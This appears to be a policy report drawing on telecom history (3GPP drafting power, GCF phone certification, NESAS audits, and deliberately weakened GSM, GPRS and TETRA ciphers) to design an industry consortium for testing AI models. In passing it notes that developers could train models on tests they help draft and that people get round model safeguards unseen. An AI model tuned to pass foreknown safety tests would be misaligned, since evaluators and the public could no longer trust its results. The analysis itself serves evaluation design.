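Two of the three authors worked for Qualcomm, a large chip maker and patent holder. The published version of *Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron and Gupta, 2018) acknowledges that Qualcomm also funded research at the centre where Baron works. Anyone can check the paper's counts against public records, but its description of the process as open and based on technical merit deserves more caution, since Qualcomm benefits from that view.

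Whether manufacturers now outweigh operators depends on the measure. Manufacturers clearly outweighed operators in patents in 2005, when only 18 companies had declared patents essential to the 3G standard. Bar and Leiponen (2009), in *Collaboration and Networking in Cooperative Standard Setting*, name manufacturers and technology companies such as Motorola, Ericsson and Qualcomm as the dominant holders. The evidence on drafting is more mixed. The three companies that most often backed new radio work between 2000 and 2003 were European manufacturers, but operators were also among the top fifteen, and both kinds of company did more than their share.

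Baron and colleagues' later figures sort members by country, not by business. Of the 279 parent companies on the 2014 list, 50 had their headquarters in the United States and 28 each in France and Britain. None of these studies shows how votes divide today among operators, manufacturers and chip makers. Manufacturers probably lead in the drafting, but the data do not prove that they can outvote their customers.

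The workload does favour large companies of either kind, because a company with two delegates cannot read every contribution. According to IPWatchdog (2021), members submitted more than 100,000 in 2021, about twice as many as in the busiest year that Baron and colleagues covered.

### Alliances outside the committee

Members also do some of their persuading outside 3GPP, in smaller industry clubs that develop or promote particular wireless technologies. The largest members belong to dozens of these clubs. *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen, 2005) found that 3GPP members with more ties to fellow members through such clubs had more success with their proposals, even after allowing for size, patents, industry and private alliances. The study compared members at one point in time, so it could not show whether the ties led to the success, and the clubs may have been keener to have companies that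 were already influential.

Leiponen's *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008) used panel data, which follow the same companies over time and so give a better idea of the order of events. The working-paper version reports two stages. Companies that joined outside consortia went on to contribute more to new specifications in 3GPP. Once they were central to the committees, they could shape the outcome further through change requests. The data come from 3GPP's first few years. A company that expects to care about a technology may also join both a consortium and a committee for that reason, so consortium membership may not have caused the greater contribution.

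The mechanism is plausible. Members of a club can settle their differences in private and bring 3GPP a polished text that already has support. This saves everyone time, but a small company may first see the proposal when it is too late to reopen it. AI developers already have a club, the Frontier Model Forum, and could bring an agreed position to any committee that deployers invited them to join.

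Suppliers can also choose their committee. According to Leiponen's 2005 paper, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found that companies using venues friendlier to technology owners were less likely to have to make concessions to users, such as free patent licences. If developers launch their planned Standards Authority, they could offer its certificate to deployers who ask for a stricter one.

Bar and Leiponen studied why companies volunteer for the drafting at all. Only 62 of 3GPP's 338 members backed any work item in 2000. They followed 44 companies through 62 radio work items between 2000 and 2003, which gave 2,728 decisions to join or stay out. For each decision, they calculated how the company's network of contacts would change if it joined.

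Companies were more likely to join a work item when it would connect them indirectly to other companies, as partners of partners. They were less likely to join when they would have to work directly with many new partners, probably because unfamiliar partners take more effort. They also preferred work items whose proposer held different kinds of patents from their own, but this result disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences among work items.

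A typical committee had about six members from two or three industries, which is some evidence against the suspicion that close rivals draft the standard among themselves. But the study measured only who joined, so it doesn't show whose design won, and companies in different industries can still share an interest in a lenient rule.

### Patents and delay

Much of the money in standard-setting comes from essential patents, which cover technology that any product built to the standard must use. Owners can charge for licenses, though 3GPP's partners generally expect the terms to be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. By 2021 companies had declared more than 72,000 families of such patents across all standards, five times as many as ten years earlier, according to figures IPWatchdog cites. In 5G, the radio network accounted for 93% of patent declarations and 70% of technical contributions,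 according to ABI Research in TelecomTV's *70% of Technical Contributions and 93% of Standards Essential Patent Declarations Focused*.

*Just-in-time inventions and the development of standards* (Kang and Bekkers, 2013) examines when companies file these patents. It covers the first 77 meetings on the 3G and 4G radio standards, held over more than 12 years, and traces the patents of all 939 participants and of people who did not attend, over 14,000 patents in total. Companies filed far more of the patents they later claimed as essential during or just before meetings than at other times, and these patents had considerably lower technical merit. Vertically integrated companies and the champions of the previous standard stood out for filing this way.

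The lower merit suggests that some companies wanted a patented detail in the standard more than they wanted a better standard. The timing alone might be innocent, since engineers often finish work just before a deadline. Kang and Bekkers conclude that such patents benefit only their owners and impose needless costs on the public. These costs are financial and fall on buyers, and they don't affect anyone's safety. Politicians also disagree about what to do about essential patents. The European Commission withdrew a proposed regulation on them, and the European Parliament has sued it for doing so, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026).

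AI testing could create a similar opening without patents, because a developer whose staff help draft next year's tests can train its model for them before anyone else has seen them. The prospect of patent royalties also gives companies a reason to pay engineers to attend meetings. A deployers' consortium would lack that incentive, so it would have to pay for the drafting itself or rely on volunteers with something to gain, such as developers and firms that sell testing tools.

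High stakes also slow committees down. Simcoe (2012) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. According to Baron and colleagues, Simcoe related the make-up of each working group to how long its documents took and to measures of their quality. Groups with more commercial interests at stake were slower to agree. Economists often model such committees as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give in first.

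The size of the effect may differ in 3GPP, which admits only organisations, whereas the IETF admits any interested individual. 3GPP's vote and its working agreements also limit how long a minority can hold out. Even so, the radio work items in Bar and Leiponen's data took about a year on average. A test for AI models that took that long to agree might be out of date by the time it was ready.

### Expertise or capture?

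One argument for unequal influence is that the best engineers should have the most say, and that equal influence would reward people for attending rather than for what they know. The companies that spend the most on research have the most solutions to offer, and experienced delegates catch errors that newcomers miss. Many members come mainly to learn what the next standard will contain, and most would rather have any workable standard than none.

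Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, offer some support for this. They used 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP and the IETF, covering 43,209 people, to study who becomes a working-group chair. Individual experience and expertise mattered most. Working for a leading company helped significantly at the IETF but not at 3GPP. ITIF (2021), a US technology-policy think tank, also judges that 3GPP's governance generally works well, though it worries about the Chinese government's ambitions in standard-setting.

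The result about chairs is weaker than it looks because the researchers controlled for experience. Delegates gain experience by attending meetings for years, and a large company can pay more people to do that, so the control excludes one of the main ways money buys influence. Qualcomm and Intel were among the sponsors of the research centre. Some disputes over chairs have reached the courts, including TruePosition's antitrust case against Ericsson.

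Older evidence gives less support to the idea that merit prevails. Weiss and Sirbu (1990) surveyed standards committees and found, according to the summary in Leiponen's 2005 paper, that a proposal did better when larger companies backed it and when its backers submitted more written contributions. Technical superiority made no significant difference, although a survey of participants is a rough way to measure it. The market power of buyers did make a significant difference, which is encouraging for deployers.

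The studies provide good evidence that a few companies shape mobile standards, and some evidence that they do so for private gain. They provide no evidence that phones became less safe or that tests became easier to pass, because the researchers measured neither. To show that kind of capture, someone would have to compare the limits that dominant companies proposed with those that independent engineers considered right, or trace later failures to tests that a committee had weakened.

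The case for letting the best contributors lead is strongest where they suffer from their own mistakes. If Ericsson or Qualcomm persuades 3GPP to adopt a poor radio design, its own products will work badly. But if an AI developer persuades a committee to adopt a weak test of whether models help with pathogens, the developer gets a certificate while the public bears the risk. 3GPP doesn't leave all questions of this sort to its members. When one region's regulators require something, 3GPP's specifications must include it as an option, and the specification groups are not supposed to debate whether to include it. A consortium acting without governments would have no such requirements to adopt, so its members would have to vote on how much risk to the public they would accept.

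## How operators and manufacturers have certified phones since 1999

At the end of the 1990s, European law stopped requiring proof that a phone worked with mobile networks. Operators and manufacturers replaced the compulsory tests with a voluntary scheme, the Global Certification Forum (GCF), which still certifies hundreds of devices a year. It is the closest precedent for a deployers' consortium because industry set it up, pays for it and votes on its rules. Most of the information about its history comes from GCF itself, especially its anniversary booklet, in which fifteen participants and partners praise it.

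### What the law stopped requiring

The European Union's *Directive 1999/5/EC* (1999) kept only some of the requirements of type approval. Every device had to be safe for its user and other people and meet limits on electromagnetic disturbance. Radio equipment also had to avoid harmful interference. Other requirements, such as working properly with networks or not harming them, applied only if the European Commission decided that a class of equipment needed them. Without such a decision, a manufacturer could legally sell a phone that often dropped calls, as long as it met the safety, disturbance and interference rules.

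Manufacturers no longer needed an authority's advance approval even for the remaining requirements. A manufacturer that followed a recognised European standard could run the essential radio tests itself, declare that the product complied and put it on sale. It had to keep the test reports for ten years in case an inspector asked for them, and governments could take a non-compliant phone off the market. So the law still protected bystanders and other users of the spectrum, who had no say in the purchase, but left the quality of the connection to the companies that would lose customers if it was poor.

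The directive also required member states to ensure that operators did not refuse, on technical grounds, to connect equipment that met the legal requirements. An operator could disconnect a phone in an emergency, or with official permission if the phone was seriously damaging the network. But it had to connect phones that merely worked badly, even though customers tend to blame the network for a bad connection.

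Legislators expected the industry to fill the gap. The directive's preamble calls voluntary certification useful, says governments may support it, and requires it to respect competition law. In a joint declaration, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission added that the Commission would watch for harm to networks and, if it became frequent, would normally make protection against it compulsory. This threat may have made a voluntary scheme more attractive to manufacturers, though GCF's history doesn't mention it.

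According to GCF's booklet, the European Community announced the change in 1995, to take effect in 1999. But the directive's footnotes date the formal proposal to August 1997, though officials may have discussed the idea earlier. The directive came into force on 7 April 1999, but member states did not have to apply it until 8 April 2000, and manufacturers could launch phones under the old rules until April 2001. The industry had more than two and a half years after the formal proposal before member states had to apply the new rules. The European Union passed a replacement directive in 2014.

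### The London Agreement

Operators first tried to build a scheme within their trade body, the GSM Association (GSMA). According to the booklet's introduction, co-signed by Adriana Nugter, who chaired the association in 1999, complexity and high costs hindered the attempt. The introduction gives no figures, but operators would presumably have had to pay for testing every new phone, on equipment that had to keep up with other companies' designs. Manufacturers already had the laboratories and engineers.

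In 1997 the operators started a Certification Task Force, which leading manufacturers soon joined. Some manufacturers resisted at first because they were glad to be rid of compulsory testing. After several months of meetings under the name Voluntary Certification Scheme, the two sides founded GCF through the London Agreement of 24 August 1999.

GCF's accounts differ on who was there. The booklet lists eight manufacturers (Alcatel, Bosch, Ericsson, Mitsubishi, Motorola, Nokia, Panasonic and Siemens) and ten operators, from Germany's DeTeMobil to Jersey Telecom. It also lists the GSM Association and ECTEL TMS, a European manufacturers' association. *25 years of GCF* (Nielsen, 2024) gives nine manufacturers and leaves out ECTEL, probably because ECTEL was counted as the ninth. Nielsen runs GCF and co-signed the booklet's introduction, so the difference is more likely a mistake than a disagreement.

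GCF's *Articles of Association* (2025) contains a third list, of 19 "founder members", including Vodafone's German company and five test houses. These companies turned GCF into an independent British company in 2008. Until then the GSM Association had handled its administration.

GCF certified its first phone, the Nokia 6210, on 17 May 2000, less than six weeks after member states had to apply the directive. Claus Andre Madsen, who worked on that certification at Nokia, recalls in GCF's booklet that both the devices and the test equipment behaved unexpectedly. The industry moved this quickly because it already had the GSM specifications, the test cases and the laboratories from the compulsory regime. A consortium for AI models would have to create most of these first.

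### A vote that needs two majorities

The main principle agreed in London was that decisions need a majority of the operators and a majority of the manufacturers. Under GCF's articles, this "double majority" is counted among full members who are present and entitled to vote. Each full member has one vote.

If 60 operators and 40 manufacturers vote at a meeting on whether to make a new test compulsory, the proposal needs votes from at least 31 operators and 21 manufacturers.

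| Operators in favour (of 60) | Manufacturers in favour (of 40) | Total in favour (of 100) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 80 | Fails, one manufacturer short |
| 30 | 40 | 70 | Fails, one operator short |
| 31 | 21 | 52 | Passes |

The first proposal would have passed easily in 3GPP, where 71% of the votes cast is enough. GCF counts members present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

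The board is also balanced, with each side electing up to six directors of its own. The chair has no casting vote, so a board split six to six cannot act. Changing the articles or charging members an extra levy requires a special resolution of both sides.

Test laboratories and makers of test equipment can join as observers. According to GCF's *Membership options*, they may propose work and help select test cases, but they have no vote. Smaller operators, and others that do not want full membership, can join for free as associates, also without a vote. No class of member represents phone users or the public.

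Equal votes slowed decisions, and GCF's booklet describes frequent disagreements in the early years. One was over how long manufacturers should have before a new test became compulsory. Madsen recalls that manufacturers wanted six months and operators two weeks. They settled on 110 days, somewhat closer to the manufacturers' figure.

A more important dispute was over what GCF could test. Colin Hamling, who represented operators in GCF for years, recalls that operators pressed for more tests, while manufacturers wanted to test only features that the core specifications explicitly defined. GCF eventually began checking that each test requirement matched one in a core specification, and it separated conformance from performance. In 2011 it added battery life, sound quality and antenna performance as optional items. An AI developer could reasonably ask a consortium of deployers to match every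 compulsory test to a specification, which would leave few compulsory tests until someone had written the specifications.

### From a work item to a certified phone

Suppose operators are opening 5G networks on a new frequency band and want phones tested on it. A member proposes a *work item*, GCF's term for a feature it can certify separately, often on one band. The proposal needs industry support before GCF adopts it.

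Specialists in GCF's working groups then choose the test cases that matter for networks in operation or under construction, usually from those 3GPP has already written. Hill's 2019 article *How GCF supports the 5G device ecosystem*, based on interviews with GCF staff, reports that member operators make these choices and try to cover the technology thoroughly at a reasonable cost.

Next, the makers of test equipment must have each test case *validated* on their platforms. Validation confirms that the equipment performs the test accurately and repeatably, which reduces the risk that a phone fails because of a fault in the simulator. Validation takes time, and when Hill wrote, 3GPP had about 6,000 test cases for 5G, of which Nielsen described the number validated as "a drop in the ocean".

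According to CAICT, a Chinese government research institute that describes the scheme for exporters, GCF sorts test cases into six classes, and a phone has to pass only those in classes A and B. GCF issues a new version of its criteria every three months, each with an expiry date, and the manufacturer picks a version that is still valid.

The manufacturer then declares the phone's features on standard 3GPP forms. An assessor, which GCF calls an Assessment Capable Entity, uses the declaration to work out which test cases apply. A GCF-recognised laboratory runs them. According to GCF's *IoT End Product Certification Guide* (2025), these laboratories are accredited to ISO 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories.

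Real networks are much messier than simulators, so engineers also test the phone on live networks that operators have opened for the purpose. These field trials became compulsory for 4G devices in 2010. When a trial involves a call between two phones, the second should be a certified model from a different manufacturer with a different chip. Otherwise both phones might be built on the same misreading of the specification and work together perfectly despite it. Hamling recalls that when few networks supported a new feature, engineers travelled widely to reach them, and that GCF often had to grant exemptions until more networks added it.

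Finally, the assessor reviews the results, and the manufacturer's certification manager files them in a folder on GCF's website with a signed declaration that the phone complies. According to CAICT, GCF's secretary checks the folder. GCF, which never tests the phone itself, then lists it and notifies its operator members.

A certificate covers the tests that applied and were available at the time. Amy Tao of the testing company Bureau Veritas recalls that some phones supported hundreds or thousands of band combinations, and that laboratories sometimes sought exemptions because they struggled to find a validated test platform for a particular combination.

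Manufacturers can also reuse test results. The maker of an electricity meter can buy a certified radio module and then test only what the meter might change, such as the antenna or the power supply. A bank that builds a chatbot on an already tested model could reuse the model's results only if it knew which ones still hold once it adds its own instructions, data and tools. That is much harder to establish than whether a new casing affects an antenna.

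### Whose laboratory, and whose money?

Manufacturers may use their own laboratories, and GCF reports that many have set up in-house test organisations with recognised status. According to a 2017 GCF brochure, a full manufacturer member must have a qualified assessor on its staff. The same company can therefore declare a phone's features, work out which tests apply, run them, judge the results and sign the declaration.

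Several checks keep this from being pure self-certification. An outside body accredits the laboratory, the test platforms have been validated, and the manufacturer must run a certified quality system. Field trials also let operators see how the phone behaves on their networks. These checks work best for tests with a definite right answer. They would do less for a safety evaluation in which the tester must decide how hard to push a model, because a developer's own testers could follow every procedure and still stop early.

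GCF found inconsistencies in testing. Kevin Spalding, who founded a company to run GCF field trials, recalls that laboratories did not all test in the same way. His company stood to gain from stricter checks on its rivals, but GCF hired an independent consultant to investigate, and the consultant's findings supported the complaint. In 2019, twenty years after its founding, GCF appointed a full-time quality manager.

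The manufacturer pays for testing, and members' fees fund GCF itself. A full operator or manufacturer pays €10,000 a year and an observer pays €5,000, according to GCF's list of fees. Even if every member at the end of October 2024 had paid the full rate for its class, the total would have been under €3.4 million a year. That is cheap for a worldwide scheme because GCF does not pay for any tests. A deployers' consortium that paid the laboratories itself would be more independent than GCF but would need a far larger budget.

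GCF's *Membership Options* makes the manufacturer fully responsible for the accuracy of a certification throughout the product's life. It also lists a right to challenge product certifications but doesn't explain how a challenge works. The clearest penalty for a false declaration is in the articles, which let members suspend or expel a company for misconduct or conduct likely to damage GCF's standing or aims. This requires a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. The company gets at least seven days' notice and may speak in its defence, but must leave before the vote. A member also loses its membership if it materially breaches the rules and does not fix the breach within 30 days of a warning.

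Expulsion would hurt a manufacturer, because only members can certify devices. But the articles provide for no fines and no compensation to operators, and GCF's history describes no expulsions. That could mean manufacturers have been honest, GCF has settled problems quietly, or nobody has checked closely. Manufacturers probably fear operators more than GCF, since an operator can stop ordering a certified phone that fails on its network.

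### How large the scheme has become

GCF certified 12 devices in 2000, all from Nokia and Motorola. The annual number rose to 119 in 2004, 420 in 2010 and 540 in 2015, then fell to 471 in 2016. By the end of October 2024 the cumulative total had reached 9,960, which implies an average of about 650 a year since 2016. Phones are no longer the largest category, as radio modules for other products made up 35.6% of certified devices in 2023 and smartphones 33.2%.

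| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer members | 175 | October 2024 |
| Operator members | 131 | October 2024 |
| Members from the test industry | 60 | October 2024 |
| Laboratories for conformance tests | 67, in 11 countries | April 2024 |
| Laboratories for field trials | 39, in 10 countries | April 2024 |
| Distinct test cases | More than 9,000 | 2024 |
| Validated test cases, counting each band or combination of bands separately | Almost 75,000 | 2024 |

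In July 2017 GCF had 107 manufacturers and 128 operators, so nearly all its growth since then has come from manufacturers. The operator figure probably includes associates, who cannot vote. When GCF became a company in 2008, only 37 of its 160 members were full members, and more than 80 were associate operators. Most operators therefore used the results and left the work to a few large ones.

The counts of test cases are less reliable than they look. In April 2024 Nielsen reported more than 88,000 validated test cases, but a few months later GCF's booklet gave the lower figure in the table. Their definitions probably differ, since the booklet includes only active cases. The paperwork has clearly grown, though. Howard Benn, a standards engineer who worked for Motorola and Samsung, recalls that 3GPP's test specifications went from 645 pages for the first 5G release to 5,294 pages two releases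 later.

GCF has also cut tests. Alexander Pabst, who spent 27 years at the test equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz, recalls that phones once had to repeat the same protocol tests on every frequency band. GCF could safely drop the repeats because engineers understood that the messages between phone and network do not depend on the frequency, so the results would be the same.

### North America and the operators' own tests

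North America has a second scheme, the PCS Type Certification Review Board (PTCRB). Hill reports that it was originally meant to serve North American operators, most of which also belong to GCF, and that CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, runs the PTCRB certification programme. According to CAICT, the two schemes refer to roughly the same standards but test the antenna differently. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets may need both certificates.

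GSMA's *IoT Device Certification Landscape* (2019), a guide for makers of connected devices, lists operator-specific tests in addition to legal approval and industry certification. Verizon, a large American operator, used to require many devices to go through its own laboratories even if they had already passed other tests. Chris Schmidt, who worked there from 2008, says in GCF's booklet that joining GCF in 2011 cut Verizon's certification costs significantly. The booklet calls Verizon the first American operator to join, although its list for the London meeting includes three American operators, which perhaps attended without becoming members.

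Verizon has nonetheless developed its own test platform, so the shared scheme has reduced separate testing without ending it. GCF claimed in a 2017 brochure that operators who actively test devices can cut their internal testing costs by as much as 80%, but it did not name an operator or explain the calculation. A chart in the brochure compares a manufacturer's testing costs with and without GCF, but gives no amounts.

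The remaining operator tests make sense because an operator may use network settings or services that few others have. AI deployers would also need to be free to run their own tests. For example, a hospital and a bank could share a test of whether a model leaks confidential data, while the hospital separately tests medical advice and the bank tests loan decisions.

### What an operator could refuse

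European operators had to connect any phone that met legal requirements, but they did not have to sell it. In many countries operators were the main sellers of phones, which they bought in bulk and often offered at a discount with a contract. When an operator turned down a manufacturer, the manufacturer lost much of its access to that operator's customers. GCF certification is voluntary, but CAICT tells exporters that products sold to GCF's operators need it.

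In practice operators have been less strict. GCF's articles do not require operators to buy only certified phones, and a joint boycott of uncertified ones could have caused problems under the competition law that the directive mentions. Danni Song of China Mobile says in the booklet that certification is not yet mandatory in Asia, though manufacturers there increasingly want it for export. Nielsen told Hill that the first 4G devices, which handled only data and had few features, were often not certified.

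Operators with new networks to fill have also sold new technology before the tests were ready, as they did in 1992. In early 2019, GCF expected to have a full set of 5G tests by the end of the year. The Oppo Reno 5G, which GCF describes as the first 5G phone on sale in Europe, reached Swiss customers that May. GCF certified the phone in 2019, but the full set of tests cannot have been ready at its launch unless they were finished more than half a year early.

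Operators have lost some of their power as more people buy phones from other shops and websites. GCF's booklet acknowledges that this has reduced the reliance on operators but gives no figures. Operators don't purchase these phones themselves, so they depend on the manufacturer having other reasons to get them certified.

Many manufacturers evidently did, because GCF has certified more devices a year since 2016 than before. A certificate helps a manufacturer sell to many operators at once, covering up to 800 networks according to GCF's brochure. It also matters to new buyers, such as makers of cars and meters, who cannot easily test a radio module themselves. Chip makers such as Qualcomm, which became a full GCF member in 2002 after some effort, have also become important. Many manufacturers now use their chips, which include the functions that GCF tests.

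### Why it has lasted

Without GCF, a manufacturer selling to five operators might have faced five separate sets of tests, so certification saved it money even when no operator threatened a boycott. Most deployers of AI models barely test them before buying, so a consortium's tests would be an added cost to developers, and deployers would have to use their purchasing power to get developers to accept it. Deployers might do better to begin with sectors such as banking, where large customers already send suppliers long questionnaires about risk.

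Operators and manufacturers also both lose when a phone fails to connect, since the caller may blame either one and either can lose a customer. This shared interest explains why manufacturers could hold a veto for 25 years without stripping the scheme of meaningful tests. It would do much less to protect a test of whether a model helps strangers build weapons, since the harm would fall on outsiders. Developers with a veto could block such a test, but without one they might not take part, as the operators' first attempt without manufacturers suggests.

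It is harder to say how much GCF has improved phones. Leif Mattisson, formerly of Ericsson, credits it with reducing dropped calls and other network problems, but the booklet offers no measurements. Phones might have improved anyway as chips matured and manufacturers learned from returns, so a convincing test would compare certified and uncertified phones of similar age and price on the same networks. The scheme's long life and growing membership show that companies find it worth paying for, but a drop in faults would be stronger evidence that it improves phones.

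GCF also set itself a limited task. Its tests establish that a phone follows the specifications and works with networks, under conditions the testers choose. They were never meant to find every way someone might deliberately make a phone or a network misbehave.

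## Security faults that telecom's own evaluations missed

Customers notice dropped calls but rarely notice eavesdropping, because a tapped call sounds normal. Interworking tests check whether a phone and a network can connect when both work as intended, whereas an attacker looks for cases that no tester tried. AI safety evaluation has both problems, since people deliberately try to get around a model's safeguards and the deployer may never learn that someone succeeded. Telecom's security record, which is considerably worse than its record of getting phones to work abroad, is therefore the closer guide to AI testing.

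### The secret algorithms of GSM

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key. Each bit added to the key's length doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 64-bit key has about 17 million times as many. These figures are upper limits on the attacker's work, because a flaw in the cipher's design may let an attacker find the key with much less.

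GSM's designers kept three algorithms secret. A5/1 encrypted calls between the phone and the base station. A5/2 was a weaker alternative for export to countries that Western governments did not trust with A5/1. COMP128 ran on the SIM card, where it proved the subscriber's identity to the network and generated a 64-bit key for each call. Experts from the state administrations settled A5/1 in 1987 and A5/2 about two years later, and reviewed both among themselves. The operators' group offered COMP128 to its members only as an example, but many adopted it.

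Governments influenced the strength of the encryption. Peter van der Arend, a Dutch engineer who worked on the standard, told the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* in 2014 that the British had wanted a key of only 48 bits, while the West Germans wanted a longer one to keep East Germany from listening. They compromised on a 64-bit key with the last ten bits always set to zero, which left 54 effective bits. This is one participant's memory after more than 25 years, but in 1994 the Cambridge cryptographer Ross Anderson had described a similar quarrel among NATO's signals agencies.

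Outsiders broke all three algorithms soon after they obtained the full designs. In April 1998 Marc Briceno, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner showed that they could extract the secret key from a SIM card that used COMP128, and so copy the card. The next year Briceno reconstructed A5/1 and A5/2 from a phone, and within the month Goldberg and Wagner found that A5/2 was extremely weak. In 2000 Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and Wagner published an attack on A5/1 that ran on a personal computer.

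The industry responded slowly. It produced new versions of COMP128, but A5/2 stayed in new phones until July 2006, when the GSMA had it removed. A stronger cipher, A5/3, had existed since 2002, yet most networks still relied on A5/1 at the end of that decade. This was partly because a network cannot switch off a weak cipher while many of its customers have phones that support no other.

### GEA-1 and TEA1

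GPRS, which brought mobile data to GSM networks around 2000, used its own secret ciphers. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Stennes, Rotella and colleagues, 2021) presented the first public attacks on them. It showed that recovering GEA-1's 64-bit key takes about as much work as recovering a 40-bit key. Park reports, in a course presentation of the paper, that ETSI's Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE) designed the ciphers in 1998. The weakness therefore existed for 23 years before anyone described it publicly.

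The weakness in GEA-1 was probably deliberate. Amzaleg and Dinur, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, also conclude that the designers presumably hid it there. An ETSI spokesperson told the magazine *Vice* in 2021 that ETSI had followed export rules that limited the cipher's strength. GEA-2 showed no sign of a deliberate weakness. The researchers could break it with about as much work as breaking a 45-bit key, but only if they already knew 1,600 bytes of the cipher's output, which is a serious obstacle in practice.

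ETSI prohibited GEA-1 in phones in 2013, according to Park. Most handsets still supported both GEA-1 and GEA-2 in 2021, according to *gea implementation* (2021), a public software version of the ciphers. After the researchers got in touch, ETSI decided that phones should drop GEA-2 as well, Ruhr University Bochum (2021) reported.

TEA1 is an encryption algorithm in TETRA, an ETSI radio standard for police, emergency services and industry. The Dutch firm Philips Crypto designed it in 1996 and 1997 as a consultancy job for SAGE, according to the online Crypto Museum. Only other members of SAGE evaluated it. The algorithm reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits. One of the developers told the museum's authors that the reduction was required for export approval and was clearly visible in the code.

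However, Zetter reports in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict non-disclosure agreement could see the algorithms. Meanwhile, TEA1 spread to pipelines, railways and electricity grids around the world.

*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) made the weakness public about 26 years after the cipher was designed. The three researchers, from the Dutch security consultancy Midnight Blue, had reconstructed the secret algorithms from a radio and could find a key in about a minute on an ordinary laptop. ETSI replied that the short key was not a backdoor and that 32 bits had been appropriate in the late 1990s. According to the Crypto Museum, the researchers then ran their program on a laptop from 1998 to show that the cipher had been breakable even then.

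ETSI later published the algorithms, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, and other cryptographers began to examine them. *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* classes three of the seven as obviously weakened. The researchers also found an odd structure in a fourth, TEA-3, that hinted at a deliberate weakness, but they could not turn it into a practical attack.

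Midnight Blue later examined the end-to-end encryption that some TETRA users add as a second layer of protection. In a device using an ETSI-endorsed solution, the researchers found an algorithm that cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*. It is unclear who uses that version.

### Government pressure or closed review?

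| Algorithm | Stated key length | Real strength | Design to public break | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | 64 bits | At most 54 bits in early networks | 1987 to 2000 | Pressure on key length, then closed review |
| A5/2 | 64 bits | Negligible | About 1989 to 1999 | Government pressure |
| COMP128 | 128 bits | Hours of access to the SIM card | By 1991 to 1998 | Closed review |
| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits | 1998 to 2021 | Government pressure, according to ETSI |
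| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits | 1997 to 2023 | Government pressure, according to a developer |

Better reviewers would have changed little where governments wanted a weak cipher. Anyone who read TEA1's code could see that it shortened the key, so SAGE's reviewers can hardly have missed it. The failure was that a railway buying radios saw a standard with an 80-bit key and had no way to learn that 48 of those bits added no security.

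COMP128 looks like an honest mistake. Its main flaw let thieves copy SIM cards and run up bills that operators might have to absorb, so the operators had no reason to want it. GEA-2 is probably a mistake too. More outside reviewers might well have caught both faults, since university researchers found the one in COMP128 soon after they had the design.

Secrecy did not always produce a weak cipher. SAGE's TEA2, reserved mainly for European police and emergency services, was as secret as TEA1, yet Midnight Blue found no comparable shortening of its key. The committee could evidently do good work in private when governments wanted a strong cipher. For 3G, SAGE published its main algorithms, and nobody has shown a practical attack on them as 3G networks use them. Publication may have helped, but governments had also relaxed their export rules by then. The record is also biased because researchers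 write papers about the ciphers they break more often than about those they fail to break.

A deployers' consortium would have a better reason for secrecy than the cipher designers had, because developers could train their models for tests they had seen. It could still publish what its tests cover and any limits a government had imposed, and let outside researchers inspect the tests under supervision. Private funding would not free it from government pressure. ETSI was an industry body when it approved GEA-1 and TEA1, but its experts still had to meet export rules.

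### How the industry evaluates network equipment

The mobile industry's approach to security is now more open. In 2019 the GSMA approved the first version of its Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), a voluntary scheme for base stations and other network equipment. Operators and manufacturers sit on the bodies that govern it. The GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2022) sets out two stages: an audit of how a manufacturer works and a laboratory test of each product.

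The manufacturer describes how it designs, writes, tests and updates its products, compares these processes with the scheme's requirements, and signs a claim that they conform. An outside auditor then checks the claim by reading documents, interviewing staff and visiting development sites. Failing any one requirement makes the whole result non-compliant.

The GSMA chooses two auditing firms by open tender, and its website lists them as atsec and NCC Group. The manufacturer picks one and contracts with it directly. The manufacturer presumably also pays for the audit. The GSMA's overview doesn't say so outright, but it lists as a benefit that one audit replaces those that manufacturers would otherwise have to "host and fund". Researchers have tested by experiment how this arrangement affects auditors.

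The auditors and the manufacturer must agree on the audit report and both sign it. The report is valid for at most two years. The GSMA receives a copy but does not review or interpret it. If the manufacturer is compliant, the GSMA may publish a summary. The manufacturer decides who else sees the full report.

For the product test, the manufacturer chooses and hires a laboratory. Anyone may own the laboratory, but it must be accredited to ISO 17025, the standard that phone laboratories also use. The laboratory checks evidence that the manufacturer followed the audited processes for this product, then runs security tests written by 3GPP's security committee. The manufacturer receives the results and can pass them to operators, who judge for themselves whether the product is secure enough. Each new release needs a new evaluation.

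An operator that doubts an audit can take the dispute to a panel of three. Each side names one member, and those two choose the third. The panel can revoke a product's evaluation or a laboratory's accreditation, but it does not handle disputes about the facts or findings in a laboratory's report. The laboratory and the manufacturer are supposed to settle those between themselves, without the operator, whose network is at risk.

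### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain had already set up a very different evaluation for Huawei, a Chinese company that had become a large supplier to British networks, because the government worried about sabotage and spying. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its staff, 39 people by the end of 2020, examined Huawei's source code and equipment for weaknesses. They needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, but Huawei employed them. Huawei also paid for the entire facility, according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013).

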